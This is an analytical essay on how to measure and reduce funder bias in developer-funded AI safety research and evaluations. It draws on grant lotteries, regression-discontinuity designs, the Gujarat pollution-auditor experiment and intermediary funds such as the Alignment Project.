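In a grant lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which clearly excellent proposals are funded without entering the lottery.

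A lottery is useful for studying funding bias because the losers are like the winners on average before the draw. The losers' later work therefore gives an estimate of $E[Y_0 \mid F=1]$, the share of grantees' studies that would have been favourable without the grants. Suppose that studies favour the developer 50% of the time among researchers who never applied, 60% among losers and 70% among winners. Then the grants account for 10 of the 20 percentage points between winners and non-applicants, and the other 10 would have existed anyway.

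Rejected projects often never happen, so they have no conclusions to compare with those of funded projects. The funder could instead compare everything that successful and unsuccessful applicants later publish on the subject. If it can find a public or philanthropic partner, the two could also fund every good proposal between them and draw lots to decide which of them pays for each. All the studies would then take place, and the researchers would know whose money they had, much as Murrie's experts knew which side had hired them.

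Lottery losers may also find money elsewhere, perhaps from another developer. If 30% of them get developer money, and that money raises the favourable share by 15 points, the difference between winners and losers will be only 10.5 points.

A lottery also can't detect influence that affects winners and losers equally. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied grant calls whose topics the funder had chosen. After a call, applicants' research moved towards its topic more than the research of similar scientists who hadn't applied, but rejected applicants moved about as fast as successful ones. Anyone who compared only winners with losers would have concluded that the scheme had no influence. Perhaps preparing an application in the hope of funding changed what people worked on, which would count as influence by the scheme. Or perhaps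 the applicants were already moving towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which explanation is right.

The lottery can also change who applies. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began using one for its small grants in 2022. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found that applications rose significantly, with the largest rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. If a developer's lottery attracted sceptics who had assumed they had no chance, it would measure the grant's effect on a different group from the developer's usual grantees.

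### What applicants had already written

To measure selection, the funder needs to know what views applicants held before they applied. Coders could rate each applicant's earlier papers as favourable to the developer or not. They should do this before the award, so that knowing who won can't affect their ratings. They should also leave out papers written after the funder announced the call, because the hope of a grant may have influenced those.

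The funder can then see at which stage selection happens. Suppose 50% of earlier papers in the field favoured developers, compared with 60% of applicants' papers, 62% of papers by applicants whom reviewers judged good enough, and 75% of winners' papers. Of the 25 percentage points between the field and the winners, 10 come from who applied, 2 from the reviewers and 13 from the final choice.

A funder can test whether it favours researchers who already agree with it and still control its awards. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which a panel chooses as usual and analysts calculate what a lottery would have done with the same proposals. Suppose a developer receives 100 good proposals, half of them from researchers whose earlier work mostly favoured it, and eight of the ten it funds come from that half. A lottery would pick eight or more from that half only about 5% of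 the time.

Earlier papers are an imperfect record of what researchers believed. New researchers may have none, and older researchers' papers may reflect previous industry funding. Papers that favour the developer may also be correct. If the evidence favours the developer, a panel that picks researchers for being careful, whatever their views, will end up with ones who favour the developer, and the ratings will look the same as if it had picked them for agreeing with the developer.

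### Near the cut-off

Funders who won't award grants by lottery often rank proposals and fund them in order until the money runs out. The last proposal funded and the first rejected are usually about equally good, so the two applicants resemble a lottery's winner and loser. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* applies this design to NIH grant applications from 1980 to 2000. Receiving a standard research grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 7% increase.

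This method measures influence only on borderline applicants. It can't measure influence on the developer's favourites, because they are at the top of the list, where no comparable applicant went unfunded. The method also fails if staff depart from the ranking, because a manager who moves a friendly proposal from just below the funding line to just above it brings selection back into the comparison. Checking whether applicants' earlier papers were equally favourable to the developer on both sides of the line would help to reveal this.

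Following only some of the applicants can also produce a false result. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to six funders. Among people who applied again, those who had narrowly missed their first grant had a higher citation impact than those who had narrowly won one. The team thinks the more likely reason is that people without funding apply again mainly when their research has gone well, rather than that failure made them better scientists. A developer that tracked only repeat applicants could similarly misjudge its influence, because researchers with unwelcome findings might not apply again.

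### Swapping who pays the evaluator

Two teams can test the same AI model, one paid by the developer and the other by a government or a foundation, much as Oostrom compared the same drugs under different sponsors. This keeps the evidence constant as long as both teams have the same version of the model, the same access and the same question. If the developer gives better access to the team it pays, that team may find more problems, and the developer's money will seem to make evaluators harsher. Because the teams are different, a gap between their reports could also mean that the developer hired the more lenient one.

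Comparing one evaluator's reports on developers that pay it with its reports on developers that don't avoids that problem, because a strict evaluator will be strict with both. SecureBio, which takes payment for only some of its evaluations, may already have the records for such a comparison. But developers that pay for outside testing may also be more careful, in which case their models deserve better reports. An evaluator might also go easy on companies that don't pay it yet, hoping they will, and its reports on the two groups would then look equally favourable even though money was influencing both.

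Combining the two comparisons removes more of these problems. Suppose developer X pays evaluator A, developer Y pays evaluator B, and each evaluator tests both companies' models. Let $y_{ed}$ be the share of evaluator $e$'s findings that favour developer $d$:

$$y_{ed} = a_e + m_d + \beta D_{ed}.$$

Here $a_e$ is the evaluator's general leniency, $m_d$ is how safe the developer's models are, and $D_{ed}$ is 1 if that developer pays that evaluator and 0 otherwise. Then

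$$(y_{AX} - y_{AY}) - (y_{BX} - y_{BY}) = 2\beta.$$

| | X's models | Y's models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A, paid by X | 75% | 60% |
| Evaluator B, paid by Y | 60% | 55% |

Both evaluators in this example prefer X's models, A by 15 points and B by five. Half of this 10-point difference, or five points, is the effect of payment. The other 10 points of A's preference come from X having safer models.

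The calculation would still be wrong if developer X had hired evaluator A because A particularly liked X's approach to safety. A's reports from before X began paying would show whether A already preferred X. Assigning developers to evaluators at random would be better still, but developers would have to give up choosing who tests their models.

### What counts as favourable?

All four comparisons require deciding whether a result favours the developer. Oostrom used the share of patients who improved, but safety papers rarely include a comparable number. It may not even be clear which result the developer would prefer, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

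One workable rule is to call a finding unfavourable if it gives the developer a reason to delay a release, restrict a model or spend more on safeguards, and favourable if it supports going ahead as planned. The funder should publish the rule before anyone applies it, because otherwise the funder could adjust the definition until the gap disappeared. Some research will be neither, such as a new tool for studying the inside of a model. If a third of projects are like this, a study that needs 170 usable results has to start with about 255 projects.

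The coders shouldn't know who paid, or they might read bias into ordinary sentences. Removing names and acknowledgements is easy, but a paper that uses an unreleased model still reveals its funder. The programme could ask the coders afterwards to guess the funder, and if they guess much better than chance, the ratings aren't really blind. Two people should also rate each paper separately to show how much the ratings depend on the reader.

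The count also has to include unpublished work, because otherwise result filtering can look just like steering, as it did in the example of the hundred researchers. The funder needs to list every project on the day of the award and get a report on each one, including abandoned ones. Getting the same information from rejected applicants will be harder, because they have no obligation to report to the funder.

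Proposals record what each researcher planned to ask, so the coders can record a change of question separately from a change of answer. For example, a grant winner who planned to study whether a model deceives its users, but then studied how to make it more helpful, has changed the question.

### How many projects would it take?

Suppose a share $p_0$ of projects is favourable without developer money and a share $p_1$ with it. The number of projects needed in each group is roughly

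$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The required sample size grows quickly as the effect gets smaller, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

| Effect of developer money on the favourable share | Projects needed in each group |
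|---|---|
| From 50% to 87.5% | about 20 |
| From 50% to 65% | about 170 |
| From 50% to 65%, but coders misjudge one result in ten | about 265 |
| From 50% to 65%, but 30% of the losers find other developer money | about 340 |
| From 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |

The rise to 87.5% comes from the steering case of the hundred researchers, and few real funders are likely to have such a large effect. A rise to 65% is closer to the average gap in medicine. If coders could reliably rate how favourable each result is on a more detailed scale, instead of sorting results into two categories, about 105 projects per group might be enough to detect the smaller rise.

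Some real programmes are large enough. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* reports that the British Academy's lottery scheme receives 900-odd applications per round and funds 27% of them. That makes about 245 winners, so a single round would be enough if at least 170 of the losers had also qualified for the draw. New Zealand's lottery for health research has produced a study of only 88 researchers. If half of them had won, a study of that size could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 78%, but not a much smaller one.

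Individual developers' grant calls look too small. The $2 million in OpenAI's December 2025 call would pay for 20 grants of the maximum size, and 170 grants would average less than $12,000. Tests of models would also accumulate slowly. If developers together released 20 models a year and two evaluators with different payers tested each one, collecting 20 pairs of reports would take a year and collecting 170 would take more than eight years.

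Several funders could pool their grants. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, judged that an experiment with real grants would be too expensive for their own research on funding, because the median grant at large US universities is $300,000. At that size, 170 grants would cost $51 million. But Stafford and colleagues point out that a funder would spend the grant money anyway, and guess that running a trial might add about £1 million.

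A lottery works only if more proposals deserve funding than the funder can afford, and there may be too few good proposals for that. Peter Favaloro, who makes AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. According to JulianHazell, grantmakers also create grants themselves, for example by recruiting people to found organisations. When a funder has persuaded a particular person to start a particular project, there are no other candidates to enter in a lottery.

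Time is less of a problem in AI safety than elsewhere. Stafford and colleagues work through a hypothetical trial in a British health programme that compares awarding grants by lottery with using an ordinary panel. It would need 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications, and making the awards would take 7.3 years. They assume 180 suitable applications a year, but the four panels they describe would supply 240, which would shorten the award period to 5.5 years. Measuring the benefit to patients would take about ten more years. An AI evaluator can finish testing a model in weeks, so a funder could compare conclusions much sooner.

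### What happens when scientists' funding changes

No funder seems to have used any of these designs to measure whether its grants change conclusions about its own products. But researchers have used similar methods to study how scientists in general respond to money, and found that moving them to a new topic is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH calls for research on particular subjects and found that scientists mostly applied when a call was already close to their own work. The size of the grant made much less difference. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) put the cost of moving a scientist by one standard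 deviation, which Myers considered a small change, at four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

This suggests that a developer who wants research on a particular topic will usually do better to find people who already work on it than to persuade others to switch. Changing topics requires scientists to learn new methods and perhaps buy new equipment. Softening the summary of a report requires neither, so scientists who can't easily be paid to change topics might still change their wording for much less money.

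Myers and Tham also found small effects when they asked American professors to imagine receiving a grant of a randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and longer or larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Changing a grant by a realistic amount, such as 15% to 30%, shifted the share choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Grant design had no detectable effect on how much they would focus on accuracy. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than what recipients do. But the professors were predicting their own behaviour with imaginary money, and Murrie's experts were poor judges of their own susceptibility. The survey also varied the size and length of the grant, not who funded it.

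Researchers who lose public money change what they produce. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) followed about 18,000 people at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. They compared people in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% with people whose fields had no such cut, using fixed effects to control for each researcher's permanent habits.

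| Outcome after a cut in federal funding | Change |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | up 29% |
| Publications | down about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | down about 80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |

Babina and colleagues think patents increased after the cuts mainly because companies replaced some of the lost money under contracts that gave them rights to the results. If the cuts had only left researchers with less money, we would expect fewer patents as well as fewer papers. More than 40% of the patents that went to private firms belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

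This is good evidence that the source of money affects what the same researchers do with their work. But the cuts changed both the amount and the source of funding, so we can't tell from this study exactly how much each contributed. Some of the effect also comes from legal terms that researchers accept openly, rather than from an unconscious bias towards a sponsor. The new patents show who owned the results, but they aren't evidence of whether the results were right.

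The New Zealand lottery is the closest thing to a true experiment on grants. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, helped compare its winners and losers over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (interval 0.79 to 1.43). So the grant could have cut publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. An increase of 7%, as in the NIH study, would have been far too small to detect in this comparison.

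The British Academy has extended its grant lottery, partly because the grants last up to two years, so a three-year trial was too short to see what the research produced. The extended trial should eventually give a more precise estimate of how grants affect output. But it will provide little evidence about funding bias, because the Academy has no product that its grantees' findings could help or hurt.

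## Which reforms of developer-funded safety research address which problem?

A developer can change how it funds safety research without first measuring its own influence. But it would have to guess whether any bias arises from selection, steering or both, because a reform that prevents one can leave the other in place.

### What each reform assumes

Contracts that guarantee freedom to publish are meant to keep the developer from interfering with what researchers write. A developer with the power to approve papers can block one (result filtering) or ask for milder wording in return for approval (steering). Removing that power stops both, but researchers may still soften a paper on their own because they hope for another grant.

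Long grants that don't depend on results reduce that temptation. A researcher with four years of guaranteed funding left has less to fear from an unwelcome finding than one whose grant ends in six months. The developer also can't drop a grantee halfway through, as drug companies dropped Winkle. But renewal pressure returns as the grant runs out, and the length of a grant has no effect on who gets the first one. If a developer gave ten-year grants to researchers who already agreed with it, their work would favour it as much as before, even if they had complete freedom.

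Registration and mandatory reporting address the problem of unfavourable results going unpublished. Registration seems to have helped with drug trials, but it may help less when a company controls the data and can look at them first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how this could happen with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and promises to publish it whatever the result. A company could run the analysis in private and invite academics to submit a plan only if it liked the result. The journal would publish every study it had accepted, but readers would still see only favourable results. An AI developer could do the same by testing a model privately and offering outsiders access only if it liked what it found.

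Researchers can also depart from a registered plan. One paper from Meta's 2020 election project disclosed about three dozen departures. Each may have had a good reason, but a plan with that many exceptions doesn't constrain a study much.

Intermediary funds, lotteries and multiple funders all address the risk that a company will pick researchers who favour it. Intermediaries and lotteries take that choice away from the company. When there are several funders with different preferences, a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. Having several funders also reduces steering, because researchers with other sources of money can risk annoying one of them. Intermediaries and lotteries do less to reduce steering if grantees know the money comes from the company and hope it will later hire them or give them access.

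Disclosure may discourage researchers from taking money they would be embarrassed to declare, but it doesn't stop selection, steering or filtering, and disclosures are often incomplete. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises an article that called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including Meta. The article's authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but gave no names.

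| Reform | Explanation it assumes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to publish without the company's approval | Steering, and filtering by the company | Selection; softening in the hope of another grant |
| Long grants that don't depend on results | Steering through renewal pressure, and selection at renewal | Selection of the first grantees |
| Registration and mandatory reporting | Result filtering | Selection; steering of the question and design |
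| Intermediary fund | Selection by the company | The intermediary's own preferences; conditions set by donors |
| Lottery among good proposals | Selection among applicants | Who applies; the choice of topic; steering |
| Several independent funders | Selection, and dependence on one payer | Preferences that all the funders share |
| Disclosure | None in particular | Selection, steering and filtering |

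The terms that AI evaluators have negotiated so far, such as SecureBio's refusal to accept payment that depends on results, mostly protect their conclusions from the developer's influence. Developers can still choose which evaluators they work with.

### Two reforms and the hundred researchers

In the example of the hundred researchers, half were friendly to the company, and 80% of their results were favourable. The other half were sceptical, and 20% of theirs were. Suppose the company, which pays 20 of the researchers, adopts one of two reforms. It can guarantee its grantees complete independence, so that money no longer changes their results, or it can choose its 20 grantees at random from all 100 researchers.

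In the table's third case, the company picks 20 friendly researchers and also influences them. I assume its money halves their share of unfavourable results, which raises their favourable share from 80% to 90%.

| Case | Agreement gap with no reform | With guaranteed independence | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 37.5 points | 37.5 points | 0 |
| Steering only | 37.5 points | 0 | 37.5 points |
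| Both | 47.5 points | 37.5 points | 25 points |

When only one cause operates, a reform that targets the other achieves nothing. When both operate, the lottery seems to work better because it cuts the gap between funded and unfunded studies by almost half, but it also makes the literature as a whole more favourable to the company. Before the lottery, 18 of the 20 funded studies and 34 of the other 80 are favourable, or 52% overall. Afterwards, half of the money goes to sceptical researchers, and funding raises the favourable share of their studies from 20% to 60%. As a result, 15 of the 20 funded studies (75%) and 40 of the other 80 are favourable, or 55% overall.

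Steering does more damage once the money reaches sceptics, because they have more unfavourable results to lose. But if the money raised everyone's rate by the same ten points, the overall share would stay at 52%. In either case, a company that judged the reform only by the agreement gap would think the literature had improved. Drawing lots and guaranteeing independence together would bring the gap to zero and the overall share to 50%.

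### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of this kind of reform comes from factory inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

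Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So auditors probably didn't take some of the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

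- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

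Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
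| Extra share of readings within the limits according to auditors, compared with the colleges (all pollutants) | 29 points | about 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

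Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

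### Selection or steering in Gujarat?

Under the new system, plants could no longer choose their auditor or reward a lenient one. Because this removed selection and steering together, the main result shows that the package worked, but not why. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts might be useless alone. For example, if the fee had been fixed but plants could still choose their auditor, they could have shopped around for a friendly one.

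Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the new system. Among all auditors, the difference was 15 points. This is some evidence of steering, because the terms of the job changed what a given firm reported. If plants had only picked lenient firms, each firm should have reported the same way under both systems.

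This evidence has limits. When the researchers used the colleges' readings to adjust for actual pollution, the difference within firms was smaller and could have been due to chance ($p = 0.12$). An audit firm can have several teams, so the same people may not have done all of a firm's audits. Plants may also have looked for firms that were willing to change their results, in which case selection made the steering possible.

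The comparison within firms also can't show which of the new terms mattered. Auditors may have become more honest because a plant could no longer dismiss them, because the fee now covered the work, or because someone might check their reports. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonuses themselves helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that year could have contributed.

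An AI evaluation, like a pollution audit, can be checked by repeating part of it. If a developer keeps a fixed version of a model available, a second team can repeat a fifth of the tests within days. A research paper on why models deceive people would be much harder to check, because two careful teams might reasonably study the question in different ways. Paying researchers for accuracy would also require somebody to know the right answer.

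Gujarat's regulator also had the legal power to close plants that didn't submit an audit, yet each year about 30% of plants in the new system submitted none. If a similar scheme for AI developers were voluntary, those with the most to hide could opt out.

### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted part of the new system. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network that includes the four experimenters, the regulator introduced statewide software in March 2015 that assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can choose. J-PAL also reports that plants now pay a fixed cost for their audits, but doesn't mention repeat measurements or accuracy bonuses in the statewide scheme.

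India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits government spending, later examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found serious faults. According to *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, only six reports estimated the total air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some of the auditors' readings didn't match the regulator's inspections or the plants' own continuous monitors. The reports also weren't public. CAG concluded that these failures defeated the purpose of the scheme.

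CAG didn't compare these reports with ones from before 2015, so its findings don't show that random assignment failed. Its sample also included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. The state government replied that its rules limit pollutant concentrations rather than total amounts, though it had told auditors to calculate the totals too.

But the regulator had little capacity to make repeat measurements, which should catch problems like the mismatched readings. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of permits it had granted under three pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. Random assignment costs almost nothing once the software exists, but checking requires staff every year.

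India has since written random assignment into national rules. In August 2025 the environment ministry issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a profession of registered auditors. These auditors must be assigned to projects at random, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on the site Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. At the end of 2025 the ministry was still choosing an agency to run the system.

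### Three funds that stand between payer and researcher

Research funders can't easily copy the whole Gujarat system, but they can copy its central pool of money. Whether this stops funders from picking researchers who already agree with them depends on who decides how to spend the pool.

The Health Effects Institute has funded air pollution research since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each normally provide about half of its core budget. Carmakers and their regulator tend to want different answers, so each has a reason to object if the institute favours the other. A committee of outside scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results, which the institute publishes whether or not its funders like them.

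In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute paid an outside team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. So carmakers' money can pay for a result carmakers don't want, though one case can't show how often the money makes a difference. AI developers could create a similar balance only if a funder with different interests contributed about as much as they did.

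Britain's gambling levy gives companies less power over the research they fund. Until 2025, gambling operators had to contribute to research, education or treatment, but could choose which organisations to support. Since April 2025 they have paid a fixed share of their revenue after paying out winnings, from 0.1% for some licences to 1.1% for online operators. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, puts the first year's total at just under £120 million. A fifth of this is for research, and most of that goes to UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. An operator that dislikes a study can't cut off its funding, though the industry can still lobby the government to change the levy.

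The new system drew criticism within months. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) describes the reaction to UKRI's call for a £10 million research centre. The call required partnerships with organisations outside universities and listed industry as one option. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, said the gambling industry could have written the research themes. He complained that the industry likes research on what is wrong with gamblers but not on what is wrong with its products.

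UKRI revised the details of the call seven times and now says it doesn't expect researchers to hold money from levy payers at the same time as its own grants. It allows contact with the industry only for limited purposes, such as getting access to a company's data, and the company can't provide funding or be a co-author.

The projects that UKRI has funded since then aren't limited to the weaknesses of gamblers, so the worst fears about its themes haven't come true. UKRI lists reviews of marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship and the commercial causes of gambling harm, alongside others on sleep, relapse and neurodivergence. The titles reveal little about what the studies will find.

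The Alignment Project is closer to what AI developers might use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, launched it in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project's funding grew to £27 million, and OpenAI gave about a fifth of this (£5.6 million). Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, along with governments, charities and investors.

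The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute's description neither mentions nor rules out a vote for the companies. The companies could influence the project in at least two ways. The project's advisers guide its research focus, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that one of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The government's grant notice, also called *The Alignment Project*, says that applicants from businesses face additional terms that reflect the funding partners' requirements.

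The institute did most of its selecting before the final stage, turning down about 700 applications on a timetable that allowed only a week for this. A lottery among the 101 finalists would not have changed those rejections. The finalists then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a sponsor the institute assigned. That probably made the proposals better, but it also let the institute influence what the finalists planned to study.

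| Fund | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Can a company stop paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | A US regulator and the motor industry | A committee of outside scientists | Yes |
| Gambling levy (research share) | Gambling operators, by law | Mostly UKRI | No, unless it gives up its licence |
| Alignment Project | Governments, AI companies, charities and investors | The UK AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers | Yes, for any later round |

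The Alignment Project may not last. The UK AI Security Institute first said that a second round would open in the summer, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who need money to continue may have to ask the developers directly, and the developers would then again choose whom to fund.

### What an intermediary costs

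When a company stops choosing grantees, the people who choose them instead may lack its knowledge. A developer's staff know which safeguards fail on their newest models and which ideas they have already tried. An outside committee might pay for work that the company finished a year ago and never published.

Access is a bigger problem, because an intermediary can hand out a developer's money but not its unreleased models. If the developer decides which grantees may test those models, it can still select researchers. UKRI's rule is one way to reduce the loss of access, since it lets a company supply data without paying for the study or helping to write it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further, suggesting secure facilities for sensitive data, with independent boards deciding who can use them. Developers would have to agree to this or be forced to, and some have good reasons to restrict access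 to a model that might help people build weapons.

Companies may also give less if they can't choose which projects they fund. Suppose a company would fund 20 projects by its favourite researchers, but would give an intermediary only enough money for eight. If the intermediary's choices are balanced, about four of the eight will go to sceptics, whereas none of the 20 would have. That could be worthwhile if the field lacks sceptical research. But if the company and its grantees agree only because they have seen the same evidence, the reform removes 12 sound projects without correcting any bias.

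A compulsory levy avoids this loss, but it needs a law with a clear list of who has to pay. Gambling operators already need licences, but AI developers generally don't, so a government would first have to define which AI companies the levy covers.

The intermediary will also have its own preferences. When several companies choose grantees separately, their preferences may partly cancel out, but a single fund applies the same preferences to every grant. In AI safety, the people qualified to run such a fund often come from the same community as the developers' staff and the evaluators, so the fund might well choose the same researchers the companies would have. Splitting the money among several funds would help only if people from different communities ran them.

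Voluntary donations can also move renewal pressure from the grantees to the fund itself. A fund that relies on three developers for most of its budget has reason to avoid projects that would upset them, even if none of them comments on a grant. Its grantees could have complete freedom and never notice the pressure, because the fund would already have rejected the proposals most likely to upset the developers. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so it didn't depend on the plants' goodwill.

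An intermediary that judges applicants by their publication records could also make the mistake of rewarding productivity that company money had paid for, as the science agency did in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

### Does it matter which explanation is right?

One could object that the distinction between selection and steering doesn't matter in practice. Both fill the literature with results that suit the company, so either way readers should be wary of company-funded work, and reformers should try to reduce its influence.

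This is right for a reader who only wants to know whether a field leans towards its funders, but not for anyone who has to choose a remedy, as the dispute over gambling research shows. Most British gambling researchers had taken money from GambleAware, a charity that relied on donations from gambling companies. Some academics wanted UKRI to exclude these researchers for at least three years. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, told Times Higher Education that this would shut out nearly every established scholar in the field.

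Whether the exclusion would be worth it depends on how GambleAware's funding influenced research. If GambleAware funded people whose methods already suited the industry, a three-year ban would only delay their return, because they would still have those methods afterwards. In that case, UKRI would do better to recruit people with other approaches. McAlaney thinks UKRI's reputation could attract psychologists who had avoided the subject because industry money made it look disreputable.

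If researchers had instead softened their findings to keep GambleAware's support, that pressure would disappear without any ban, because GambleAware was due to close in 2026. A three-year exclusion makes most sense if the money created loyalties or habits that outlast the grant but fade with time. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said that a delay of five years is generally good practice in such fields. But the right length depends on how quickly the influence fades, which nobody seems to have measured.

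The objection is more convincing when someone can impose a full package of reforms. Gujarat's regulator didn't need to know whether plants had picked lenient auditors or corrupted honest ones, because the new system addressed both problems. An AI developer that funds research voluntarily is more likely to adopt only one or two reforms, probably those that constrain it least. For example, a company that has already chosen researchers who agree with it gives up little by promising them academic freedom.
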